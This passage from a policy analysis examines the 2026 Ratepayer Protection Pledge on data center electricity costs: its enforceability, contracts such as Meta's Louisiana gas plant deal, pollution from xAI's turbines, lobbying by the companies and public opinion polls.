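The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which generally opposes new regulation, made the fullest argument against turning the pledge into law. In the group's *TPA Welcomes Trump’s Tech Energy Pledge, Warns Against Mandates and Unequal Treatment* (2026), Juan Londoño argues that power markets differ too much for a single rule. The cheapest option may be a new power plant beside the data center in one region and a transmission line that also helps other customers in another. A badly designed mandate could force companies to build the wrong one. Londoño adds that large customers give utilities steady revenue for maintaining the grid, so data centers could lower other people's bills.

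The argument about revenue is sound where the grid has spare capacity, and the Electric Power Research Institute's results support it. The argument about flexibility is a good reason not to require a particular technology, but regulators could still require companies to cover their costs in whatever way is cheapest, and state commissions can adapt such a requirement to local conditions. Londoño also overstates the pledge's flexibility by praising it for letting companies decide whether to add generation, pay for grid upgrades "or" negotiate rates, when the companies promised to do all three.

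Londoño also demanded equal treatment for factories and other large users. This makes economic sense because a steel mill that needs 100 megawatts puts as much pressure on capacity prices as a data center with the same demand at the same times. Equal treatment is also compatible with a mandate. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) accepts that customers using 100 megawatts or more should pay for the infrastructure upgrades they need, as long as the law doesn't single out data centers.

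The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, was more confident that companies could find the power. Ellis (2026), in *AFPI Responds to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, points to the country's large supplies of gas, uranium and coal. But fuel isn't the main constraint in PJM, where new plants face slow permitting and long waits to connect. Trump went further in July, saying that family electricity bills would "actually come down" because companies would have power left over to put into the grid (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*). The pledge, however, commits companies to add extra capacity only "where possible."

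Some defenders of the industry think there was little to fix. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, said in The Daily Signal's *DeWine Takes Action on Data Centers* (2026) that the law in all 50 states already stops commissions from shifting a large user's costs onto households. Brian Janous, Microsoft's former head of energy, called the companies' promises meaningless because data centers had been paying their own way "from day one," according to Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*. Regulators generally try to charge each group of customers for the costs it causes, but that does not address higher prices in a regional market.

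A better defense is that the pledge changed the politics. Klaus and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, say that a year earlier there was no agreement that a problem existed. According to Ruddock, Energy Secretary Chris Wright denied as recently as February that data center demand was connected to higher bills. Now the largest companies have publicly accepted that other customers shouldn't pay for their growth. Klaus and MacCarthy think this makes it easier for politicians to support both AI and protections for ratepayers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says donations don't influence its authors. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer Protection Reality Part 1* similarly calls the pledge a "constructive signpost" but notes that it doesn't directly change any state or federal policy.

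### Four claims that critics run together

Critics tend to argue together that the pledge isn't binding, that it is vague, that the companies don't mean it, and that it addresses the wrong harm. Each complaint can be true or false independently of the others, and each calls for different evidence.

The claim that the pledge isn't binding is correct. To refute it, someone would have to identify a penalty or a person with the right to enforce the pledge. Some supporters have nonetheless wrongly described it as an obligation. In a statement included in the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026), the America First Policy Institute said that companies "will be required" to cover their own costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026) likewise says that the pledge "would require" data center operators to do so.

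PPL's chief executive, Vincent Sorgi, said that its utilities had been early to adopt "enforceable tariffs" for large customers, and Oklahoma Gas & Electric pointed to one it had proposed. Such tariffs can protect customers whether or not anyone has signed a pledge. To credit the pledge for them, supporters would need to show that a company accepted terms it would otherwise have refused.

Green is partly right that the pledge lacks mechanisms. The companies named some, such as separate rates and payment for power they don't use, but left out amounts, dates and any way to check compliance. It also isn't clear which data centers the pledge covers. Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins quoted by Latitude Media, says it could mean returning ratepayers to where they would have been without the data center boom, or it could exempt existing data centers. The first commitment refers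 to "new energy demands," which supports the narrower reading, but the opening promise to prevent price hikes has no such limit. To test whether the wording is precise enough, a company, its utility and a consumer advocate could each calculate what the company owes under the pledge and see whether their answers are close.

Insincerity is the hardest charge to prove because it is about motives. The most useful evidence is how signatories respond to binding versions of their own promise. Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that the same companies were opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises." In Louisiana, a judge ordered Meta to turn over information about a plan to build seven gas plants for one of its data centers, and Earthjustice says Meta filed motions to challenge the order. *Talk on Data Center Reform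 is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* (Jacobs, 2026) argues that utilities and data center companies have passed up many chances to protect consumers.

This evidence comes from the companies' opponents and doesn't rule out other explanations. A company might support paying its costs and still oppose a bill that goes further. California's SB 57, for example, at one point also required data centers to run entirely on zero-carbon power by 2030. The charge would be much stronger if companies fought a rule that went no further than the pledge. Their support for a rule that cost them money would weaken it considerably.

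The last claim, that the pledge addresses the wrong harm, would remain even if the companies kept every promise about electricity. Ruddock cites research that puts the public health cost of air pollution from data centers' energy infrastructure at more than $5.5 billion nationwide over five years. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion to data centers in a single capacity auction, so in dollar terms bills also look like a serious concern. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because higher capacity payments mostly move money from customers to power plant owners, while pollution makes people ill, and much of the damage falls on those who live nearby.

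The pledge includes a promise about jobs, but Green says a finished data center often employs just 20 to 50 people, so hiring locally can't do much for most towns. Keeping the pledge could also worsen pollution. Elena Schlossberg, who leads a group opposing data centers in Northern Virginia, told Ruddock that when companies bring their own power generation, the neighbors get gas turbines that sound like jet engines.

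## Can anyone hold a signatory to the pledge?

Nobody can enforce the pledge itself. A company that broke it might face bad publicity and an angry president, but the text gives nobody the right to fine or sue the company. An individual promise from the pledge can still become binding if a company agrees to it in a contract with a utility, a state commission orders it, or a legislature makes it law. All three can also bind companies that never signed the pledge.

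### What an enforceable promise needs

Enforcing a promise requires a precise statement of what the company owes and what counts as a breach, information about what the company has done, a right to complain, and a penalty to ask for. The White House's pledge text and proclamation lack most of these.

| What enforcement needs | The pledge | The proclamation |
|---|---|---|
| A defined duty | Partly there. Companies "will pay for all new power delivery infrastructure upgrades," but some other promises apply only "where possible" | The preamble has "must pay for the full cost," but neither numbered clause orders anyone to pay |
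| A baseline | None. Companies will protect consumers from "price hikes due to data center energy and infrastructure requirements," with no starting date or method of calculation | None. Data centers "will not increase household electricity costs" |
| Reporting | None | None |
| Someone entitled to complain | None | None |
| A penalty | None. The words "no matter what" appear only in Trump's appeal to the companies | None |

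*White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the pledge's main means of enforcement as "reputational and political." *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*, by the law firm McDermott, says the commitments have no specified duration. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* reports that companies can sign on or off at any time, although Trump had earlier called the pledge "mandatory."

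The missing baseline may be the most serious gap, because without one even a company that kept the opening promise couldn't prove it. Suppose a household's bill rises by $15 a month after a data center opens nearby. Part of the increase might pay for storm repairs, part for natural gas, and part for a power line that serves both the data center and a growing suburb. To tell whether the company broke its promise, someone would have to calculate what the bill would have been without the data center. Monitoring Analytics makes a similar calculation for PJM's capacity auctions, but only for all data centers together. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media in July that it is hard to separate the costs of serving data centers from those of serving other customers.

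The companies could have filled some of these gaps without a new law by choosing a starting date, agreeing to publish what they spend on new supply and grid upgrades for each data center, and hiring an outside auditor to check the figures. Investors may still learn a little, since Perkins Coie regards large take-or-pay obligations as material enough to disclose. But those disclosures wouldn't show how household bills had changed.

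Amanda Garcia, a senior attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told Inside Climate News that accountability "wouldn't be practicable" even if the pledge provided for it, because hundreds of state and local decision makers determine where data centers go, how they get power and who pays. That is a good argument against expecting one federal enforcer to police every rate, but it is not a reason the companies couldn't report their own spending once a year.

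### Why the White House can't supply the rest

A penalty is harder to add because the president can't create one by proclamation unless the Constitution or a statute gives him the power. Presidents can impose some tariffs by proclamation, for example, because Congress has passed laws that let them. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Proclamations* quotes a 1957 House committee study, which concluded that proclamations without such authority "are not legally binding and are at best hortatory," meaning they only urge people to act. Trump's proclamation on the pledge cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but names no particular law.

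FERC can't enforce the pledge either, since states control retail rates. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Intelligence, told Latitude Media in March that FERC lacks this authority and that enforcement would take a coordinated effort by FERC, regional grid operators and state commissions.

In October 2025, the Energy Department suggested that FERC take charge of the terms on which data centers and other large loads connect to the grid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026). FERC had never claimed authority over retail customers' connections, and state regulators warned that doing so would interfere with their power to set retail rates. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, but the law firm White & Case notes that FERC expressly declined to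 claim any new jurisdiction over those loads' connections. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the orders did not intrude on the states' authority over retail sales.

The Washington Examiner reported that federal regulators hoped the resulting reforms would give FERC the information it needs to enforce the companies' commitments. The reforms might let FERC enforce part of the promise to pay for grid upgrades. According to Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), FERC told PJM that its rules may be unjust partly because they don't require a standard agreement making large customers bear the costs and risks of the network upgrades they need. Such an agreement could define the pledge's phrase "adequate network upgrade costs", and it would also apply to companies that never signed. But FERC left it to the states to prevent cost shifts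 among retail customers, including households.

Congress could give federal regulators more power, though Brookings researchers quoted in The Next Web's *Trump’s data centre power pledge draws scepticism from energy experts* warn that federal statutes "cannot readily override" state commissions. The bill that a House committee approved in July would only require commissions to consider making data centers cover their own costs. State law can also hinder a company that wants to keep the pledge. The R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier* argues for letting businesses choose their own electricity suppliers, which many states don't allow.

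The White House has already run into similar limits with the statement of principles it signed with the PJM governors in January. In July its spokeswoman, Taylor Rogers, complained that PJM had failed to implement the statement. According to Boak and Daly, she could only "strongly" advise PJM to act "before it is too late."

### From the pledge to a contract

The promise to pay for power "whether they use the electricity or not" probably has the clearest route to becoming binding. A utility proposes a minimum charge, either in a tariff for all large customers or in a contract with one of them. The state commission usually hears from other customers and their advocates before it approves, rejects or changes the proposal. Once the company signs up for service on the approved terms, the utility can bill it for the minimum even if the servers never run.

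We Energies, a Wisconsin utility that had applied for a tariff for very large customers, objected to such a minimum charge as "not founded in fact or precedent," according to WisPolitics. It planned to work with FERC and a transmission company to bill data centers for new power lines once the lines were running. Commissioner Kristy Nieto of the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin replied that the commission needed to protect existing customers in the meantime, and the commissioners approved a minimum charge. The commission's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) explains that utilities need its approval for any new tariff, so We Energies couldn't put its own version into effect.

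A contract with a single company may need the same approval. In an April 29 order, the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) summarized testimony about a contract between Google and Indiana Michigan Power, which serves Google's data center in Fort Wayne. The contract would take effect only with the commission's approval. Google also agreed to transfer generating capacity to the utility on a set schedule, something the pledge lacks.

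Binding rules can require less than the pledge promises. Read literally, the pledge commits companies to paying for all the power and infrastructure that utilities bring online for them. Under the Virginia rules that Klaus and MacCarthy describe, data centers above a certain size must pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of their generation costs, for at least 14 years. If a data center used no power and its share of a new power plant cost $100 million a year, the utility could be sure of only $60 million. But the company would have signed a contract for that $60 million and put up collateral, while nobody could use the pledge to collect the full $100 million.

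A contract also avoids the baseline problem, because nobody has to estimate what household bills would otherwise have been. The utility only has to compare what the company owes with what it has paid. Households aren't parties to the contract, though, so they depend on the utility to collect the money and on the commission to make sure it does.

A state law can reach further because it can cover companies and utilities that made no commitment. In May, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. DeSantis was also one of only three Republican governors who declined to sign the pledge, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026). Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, signed the pledge, but the state's legislature considered a bill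 with a similar aim this year and didn't pass it, so customers there have to rely on their utility commission.

### Do more signatures help?

The White House names The Wall Street Journal among the skeptics who questioned whether anyone could enforce the pledge. It answers that everyone who sets power prices has now signed, but this overlooks the state commissions. In a statement the day after the March signing, their national association, NARUC (2026), welcomed the president's efforts and his recognition that states are responsible for the rates and contract terms that prevent cost shifts, but it made no promise about how its members would rule.

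Governors are an imperfect substitute for commissioners. Some governors manage their state's commission, States Newsroom reported, but in Georgia voters elect the commissioners. A governor's signature also carries no more legal weight than a company's. The Idaho Governor's Office describes the expanded pledge as "voluntary" in *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House* (2026).

A utility's signature is most useful where the utility sets its own rates, as many cooperatives, city-owned utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority do. These utilities could adopt a minimum charge for data centers without a state commission's approval. But the pledge doesn't require them to, and it gives customers no grounds for complaint if they don't.

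Utilities are also poorly placed to hold data center companies to the pledge, because both usually want the data center built. Ari Peskoe of Harvard told Inside Climate News that utilities weren't charging data centers the full cost of grid upgrades because the utilities wanted to attract them and profit from the boom. If a utility gives a data center company a discount and recovers the difference from households, both signatories gain, so neither has a reason to object. Households would have a reason to object, but the pledge gives them no rights.

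Signatories may not agree on which customers need special terms. When the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission was drafting a model tariff for large loads, Amazon and Google generally supported a threshold of 50 megawatts for a single customer. PPL and FirstEnergy, which own utilities in the state, suggested 200 megawatts, partly to avoid including ordinary factories. All four companies have now signed the pledge, but it contains no threshold, so it couldn't have settled their disagreement. The commission's *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026) set the threshold at 50 megawatts, but the order is only guidance for utilities.

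Most of the White House's examples of the pledge at work involve contracts. Its *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) lists benefits in seven states, and in five of them it cites deals between utilities and data center companies. Latitude Media reported that all the utility deals predated the pledge. It also cited a Latitude Intelligence analysis that found 25 utilities with tariffs, in force or proposed, that largely resemble the pledge's framework. The strongest argument for collecting more signatures is that they might encourage utilities and states that have been slower to act, which Latitude Media thinks is possible.

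### Something for regulators to cite

Klaus and MacCarthy, who credit the pledge with changing the politics, still want states to enforce it. They write that only some states have put the pledge into law or regulation so far, and only in part. Commissions can often act on their own, but Klaus and MacCarthy want legislatures to set the policy and direct commissions to carry it out. The commissions would then have to work out in detail how to divide the costs of plants and lines fairly.

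The Regulatory Assistance Project also sees the pledge as useful but is less confident that the companies can keep it. It expects them to have "a difficult time living up to such a guarantee," especially in parts of PJM. It thinks that data center cases before state commissions will help but that the wider regulatory system also needs to change. Silverman likewise told Latitude Media that no state can fully protect itself from higher market costs, so PJM and FERC will ultimately have to act. Regulators who cite the pledge can therefore do more about minimum charges and grid upgrades than about market prices.

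In a commission hearing, a consumer advocate could ask a company's witness why it opposes a minimum charge after promising at the White House to pay for power it doesn't use. The company could answer that it only promised to "voluntarily negotiate" its rates and never accepted this charge. The commission would still decide the case on the evidence and state law, but the company might find it awkward to argue against the principle. Perkins Coie expects the pledge to serve as a benchmark in disputes over who pays, even for companies that didn't sign it. Zenkin agrees that commissions could put the pledge's terms into tariffs but points out that "nothing in the pledge requires them to."

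There is little sign that commissions have used the pledge this way, and decisions that cite it as a reason are hard to find. Pennsylvania's order came eight weeks after the signing, but the commission had begun the case in April 2025 and published a draft that November, so the pledge can't have prompted it. Cases like this can take a year or more, and someone may well have raised the pledge in a filing that went unnoticed.

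Politicians have been quicker to use the pledge. When FERC issued its June orders, Energy Secretary Chris Wright praised them and said the administration was "delivering on" the pledge. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he wants to put it "into statute."

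## Have the companies done what they pledged?

Outsiders can't tell whether most of the companies have kept their pledges. The deals that supporters cite mostly date from before March 4, and there seems to be no public record of what each company has done since. The best-documented new case is Meta's data center in Louisiana. Under the proposed contract, Meta would pay most of the cost of building seven gas plants, but other customers would share some of the running costs and might have to finish paying for the plants after Meta's contract ends.

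### Deals from before the signing

In the week of the signing, Power Magazine went through what the companies had already arranged with utilities and power suppliers.

| Company | Earlier arrangement | Commitment it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Long contracts with minimum charges and financial guarantees, in utility cases in five states | Paying for power whether or not it uses it |
| Google | A framework from early 2025 with guaranteed minimum payments and upfront collateral | Paying for power whether or not it uses it |
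| Meta | Deals for 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035 | New supply |
| Microsoft | Support for a Wisconsin rate that would charge very large customers the full cost of serving them | Separate rates |
| OpenAI | Separate utility arrangements for its Stargate data centers in Wisconsin, Michigan and Texas | New supply and separate rates |
| Oracle | 2.3 gigawatts of gas generators at sites in Texas | New supply |

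Microsoft announced its support for the Wisconsin rate on January 13, according to TechInformed, as part of a plan to win over the communities where it builds. These arrangements are good evidence that companies can do much of what the pledge asks. But the pledge can't have caused them, because the companies made them weeks or years earlier.

Some of the companies' projects might not satisfy even the first commitment, which calls for power from new or "otherwise additive" plants. Google plans to restart the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, which would clearly add supply. But Oracle and the developer Related Digital are powering a Stargate data center in Michigan from the utility DTE's existing resources, supplemented by new batteries. Batteries can help at peak times, but they store electricity rather than generate it.

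The third commitment, to pay for unused power, could have been tested early. Two days after the signing, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, partly because OpenAI's demand forecasts had changed. Meta was in talks to lease the expansion site. If a utility had already built the extra 0.8 gigawatts of capacity and no other customer had wanted it, Oracle and OpenAI should have paid for it under the pledge.

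xAI made one of the more specific promises at the signing itself. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, who represented xAI that day, said it would develop 1.2 gigawatts as the primary power source for its Colossus supercomputer, on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, and do the same for every additional data center. Shotwell also promised enough batteries there to back up the city of Memphis.

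It is hard to find evidence that companies have voluntarily offered their backup generators to the grid since March. The Energy Department's emergency order in May let PJM direct such generators to run, so it doesn't show what their owners would have done otherwise. Utilities file contracts with data center companies in state regulatory cases and often black out the terms. A company could therefore have signed several that fit the pledge without attracting much attention, so the lack of well-known examples is weak evidence that it has done nothing.

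### Meta's gas plants in Louisiana

In August 2025, Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants for the Hyperion campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, under a 15-year contract with minimum bills and a termination fee (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). On March 27, 2026, 23 days after Meta signed the pledge, its utility, Entergy Louisiana, announced an agreement for seven more (Blum, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*, 2026). The seven would cost $12.9 billion, according to S&P Global.

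Meta and Entergy must have started negotiating before the pledge, but their deal is still a useful test of it because regulators haven't approved the terms yet. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Entergy said the agreement would ensure Meta "pays its full cost of service" and save other customers more than $2 billion over 20 years. The Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, was more cautious. *Entergy’s New Mega-Deal*, its paper on the agreement, found that Meta would fund "most" of the new generation and transmission, and asked who would pay after the contract expired.

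Much of the public detail about the deal comes from opponents who studied Entergy's filing. Burgess (2026), a utility consultant, testified for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group. Paul Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued against the deal in *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (2026). Although both oppose the deal, the contract terms they describe are Entergy's.

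Meta would owe a minimum monthly charge for 20 years, large enough to cover the plants' construction, Entergy's return on its investment, fixed upkeep, taxes and insurance. It would also make an upfront payment toward financing costs during construction. These terms are close to the pledge's promise to pay for unused power.

Entergy would recover the cost of fuel, pipeline capacity and major maintenance through a charge that all its customers pay, including Meta. Maintenance alone would cost about $10.3 million a year at each plant, or $72 million for all seven. If Meta paid half of the charge, other customers would pay $36 million of the maintenance cost. They would pay more if Meta used less electricity than it forecast, because Entergy would still have to pay for the pipeline capacity it had reserved.

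Meta and Entergy would also each fund part of the transmission work. Meta would fund the local lines, nine switching stations and a 90-mile high-voltage line. Entergy would fund another line of about 150 miles and a switching station, at a combined cost of nearly $1.5 billion. Utilities ordinarily recover such spending from their customers, and Meta would be only one of Entergy's, though a very large one. The pledge says companies will pay for "all" the delivery upgrades their data centers require, so Meta would need to show either that it was repaying this cost or that the line served other needs.

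The largest sum at stake may be the cost still unpaid when the 20-year contract ends in 2048. Entergy plans to spread the cost of the four plants in Richland Parish over 20 years, but the cost of the three in Pointe Coupee Parish over 32. It expects to have paid off about 75% of the cost of the plants and batteries by the end of the contract. Arbaje calculates that the other 25% would be about $3.4 billion. Most of it would come from the Pointe Coupee plants, which would start running around the beginning of 2031 and have nearly half their cost left in 2048.

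Other customers wouldn't necessarily lose all of that money, because they would also get the plants' output. If Louisiana still needed the power in 2048, a partly paid-off plant could be a good bargain. If Meta left and the power wasn't needed, those customers would be paying for plants that were no use to them. Burgess recommends that if Meta doesn't renew, regulators let Entergy recover at most $2 billion of the remaining cost from its customers, and only if they find the plants are still in use and needed.

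Meta could also leave early, and Entergy could then ask to keep the plants and charge its customers for whatever Meta's payments hadn't covered. Arbaje points out that Entergy would have a reason to, since it earns a return of about 9.7% on such investments. Burgess wants Meta to provide collateral worth at least half of the plants' remaining cost. For the first phase of the campus, opponents also worried about how Meta had paid for the buildings. Meta sold 80% of the data center to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and now leases it for four years at a time, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. Before Meta signed the pledge, regulators declined to investigate that arrangement.

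Entergy's claim that other customers will benefit depends on a fairly small margin. It projects $28.5 billion in costs and $30.4 billion in revenue over 20 years, a surplus of $1.9 billion. If Meta doesn't renew, the surplus falls to $991 million, or about 3.5% of the costs. Arbaje compares this margin with the first three plants and related infrastructure, whose projected cost rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May. Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*, reported in November that one of those plants was over its original budget. The comparison is a little unfair if Meta's minimum charges rise with construction costs, since Meta would then absorb an overrun. But those charges wouldn't protect other customers from higher fuel or maintenance costs.

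A separate deal to buy a gas plant in Texas could affect bills sooner. *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (Axios, 2026) cites a consultant's finding that the purchase could raise the average Entergy Louisiana bill by $8 or more. *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost* (Walton, 2026) reports that the utility has since looked for ways to reduce the cost of the $1.8 billion deal, which one analyst called "increasingly in doubt." Whether the increase should count against Meta depends on whether Entergy would have needed the plant without Meta.

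The public can't check many of these figures. The public version of Burgess's testimony blacks out Meta's maximum demand, the schedule on which it would grow, and the size of the upfront payment. Entergy also keeps confidential the data center's load factor, which is its average demand as a share of peak demand. The load factor matters because a data center that runs below its forecast brings in less revenue. When opponents asked Entergy to justify the need for seven plants, it referred to Meta's own claims, according to Arbaje. The opponents couldn't put formal questions to Meta, which isn't a party to the case.

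They therefore subpoenaed Meta for evidence about its investment, jobs and power demand, and an administrative law judge sided with them. Meta argued that the information was irrelevant to the decision and that releasing it could expose proprietary technology. On August 12, the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted 3–1 to let Meta withhold it, according to WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026). The commission could have protected any trade secrets by letting the opponents' experts see the figures under seal, as it already does with other confidential material in the case.

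The commission's independence is also in question. The day before that vote, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Tracked changes* that an Entergy executive had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions. Entergy signed the pledge in July. The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on December 16, under a fast-track process that does not require Entergy to seek competing bids. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that Louisiana groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted the process without telling the public.

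### xAI's turbines in Memphis

A company can follow the pledge's advice to bring its own power and still harm people nearby. Ruddock writes that xAI powered its data centers in South Memphis, Tennessee, with unpermitted gas turbines. The turbines released formaldehyde and other carcinogens into neighborhoods that already suffered from industrial pollution.

On-site turbines spare other customers some costs, but people who live nearby breathe the exhaust and may get sick from it. Ruddock cites research that puts the health costs of emissions from one data center campus in Northern Virginia at close to $100 million a year. That estimate doesn't transfer directly to Memphis, where the equipment and the number of people nearby are different, but it suggests the harm can be large compared with the savings on bills.

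The pledge contains no promise about pollution, so any limits on it have to come from air permits. Permits for gas plants often take 12 to 18 months, and the Trump administration wants to speed them up so that companies can supply their own power sooner. In September 2025, the EPA said developers could pour foundations and put up outer walls before they had an air permit. Earthjustice and two other environmental groups replied that the agency had no authority to allow this. The guidance covers only construction, so companies would still need a permit to run a turbine. If xAI uses gas turbines to supply the 1.2 gigawatts it promised at the White House, the effect on Memphis will depend on how strict the permits are and whether anyone enforces them.

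### Lobbying against binding rules

In August, Ben Green told The Wall Street Journal that companies said they wanted to be good neighbors but were "fighting back against moratorium bills and other regulations" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *Can tech companies win over communities skeptical of AI data centers?*). He is right that what the companies say differs from what they do, but opposing a moratorium doesn't break the pledge, because they promised to pay for their power, not to stop building.

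In Georgia, a bill to make data centers pay for the energy infrastructure built to serve them stalled around the time the pledge was signed. According to Ruddock, Georgia Power and the data center industry opposed the bill. Georgia Power has since joined the pledge and is on the White House list of signatories. A similar effort in Washington State also failed after heavy opposition from the industry.

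The lobbying against the Georgia bill is some of the best evidence for critics who doubt the companies' sincerity, because the bill's aim was very close to the pledge's. But the evidence doesn't identify which companies lobbied. Every March signatory except xAI belongs to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that reportedly opposed ending Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers, but the group's position may not match each member's. Companies can also have honest reasons to oppose a bill like Georgia's, such as the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's worry about badly designed mandates.

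Some signatories have supported binding rules other than legislation. Microsoft backed the Wisconsin rate, and Amazon has taken part in rate cases in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Virginia. In Indiana, regulators approved an agreement between Amazon and the utility NIPSCO that is supposed to save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years. Companies may prefer these cases to legislation because they can negotiate the terms. If so, they may be willing to pay their own power costs, but only at prices they have helped to set.

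### Is anyone keeping track?

No government agency or research group appears to track compliance with the pledge. The White House web page lists the five commitments and the signatories but has no information on progress. The Pelican Institute proposed a checklist for the Louisiana deal, which included whether Meta would pay 100% of the cost of new generation and grid upgrades. Others could ask the same questions about any large contract, but only if its terms were public.

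Researchers have done something similar for an earlier set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House about AI safety, such as testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Each company got a point for every question on which it had published evidence, by the end of 2024, that it was keeping its word.

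The 16 companies in the study scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The study covered five of the original signatories of the electricity pledge: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five scored above the average, at 60% or more. Oracle and xAI weren't in the study.

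These scores are a poor basis for predicting whether the companies will pay for power plants. They measure what a company disclosed, so one that kept a promise without disclosing it would get no credit. The companies also held most of the information about those commitments, whereas a utility and a state commission will see at least part of an electricity contract. And the study couldn't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior.

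The study's findings about design apply better to the electricity pledge. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording and the lack of a monitoring system for the 2023 commitments, and the electricity pledge has both problems. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, explaining what they did to meet each part and whether they changed their behavior. For the companies that signed in March, that report would have been due in early September.

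Without such reports, outsiders can't compare the new supply each company has paid for with the demand it has added, or see how much it has contributed to shared grid upgrades. They often can't see what it would owe if it closed a data center early. To show that the pledge made a difference, a company would also have to disclose the terms it was offering utilities before March and those it has accepted since.

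## How strong is public opposition to data centers, and is it about electricity bills?

About seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center built near them, and in some states opinion turned against them within months. Many worry about their electricity bills, but most opponents give other reasons when pollsters ask them to answer in their own words. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers on nearly every local ballot measure about them. Democrats who had campaigned against data centers won major races the same day, though it is hard to tell how much the issue helped them.

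### What the polls found

From March 2 to 18, 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and only 7% were strongly in favor. The sample was 1,000 adults, according to Techstrong IT's *Survey reveals emerging backlash against nearby data centers*. Fewer respondents, 53%, opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. The companies signed the pledge on the third day of interviews, so the survey is close to a baseline for measuring the pledge's effect on public opinion.

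Opposition to data centers in Wisconsin grew unusually fast. In October 2025, the Marquette Law School Poll asked 846 registered voters there whether the costs or the benefits of data centers were greater. The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) reports that 55% chose the costs and 44% the benefits, with almost no difference between the parties. When Marquette Law School (2026) polled the state again from February 11 to 19, the split was 70% to 29%. Republicans' views had barely changed, but the share of Democrats who thought the costs were greater had risen from 56% to 85%, according to Marquette Today's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026). The poll's director, Charles Franklin, called it one of the most sudden changes of opinion in the poll's 14 years. In October he had linked the lack of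 a party gap to candidates not yet having campaigned on the issue, so Democrats may later have been influenced partly by their own politicians.

Virginians, who have lived with data centers for longer than most people, have also become less comfortable with them. In a Washington Post-Schar School poll of 1,101 registered voters there from March 26 to 31, 2026, only 35% said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, down from 69% in 2023 (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned*).

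In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 65% of the 1,000 adults they surveyed nationwide opposed data centers in their communities. They report in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed.

Opposition to data centers kept growing after the companies signed the pledge, though Trump had expected it to change people's minds. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) puts opposition at 61% among 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19, up 12 points in four months. Many respondents may never have heard of the pledge, so the increase doesn't show that it fails to persuade people who know about it.

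### How the wording changes the answer

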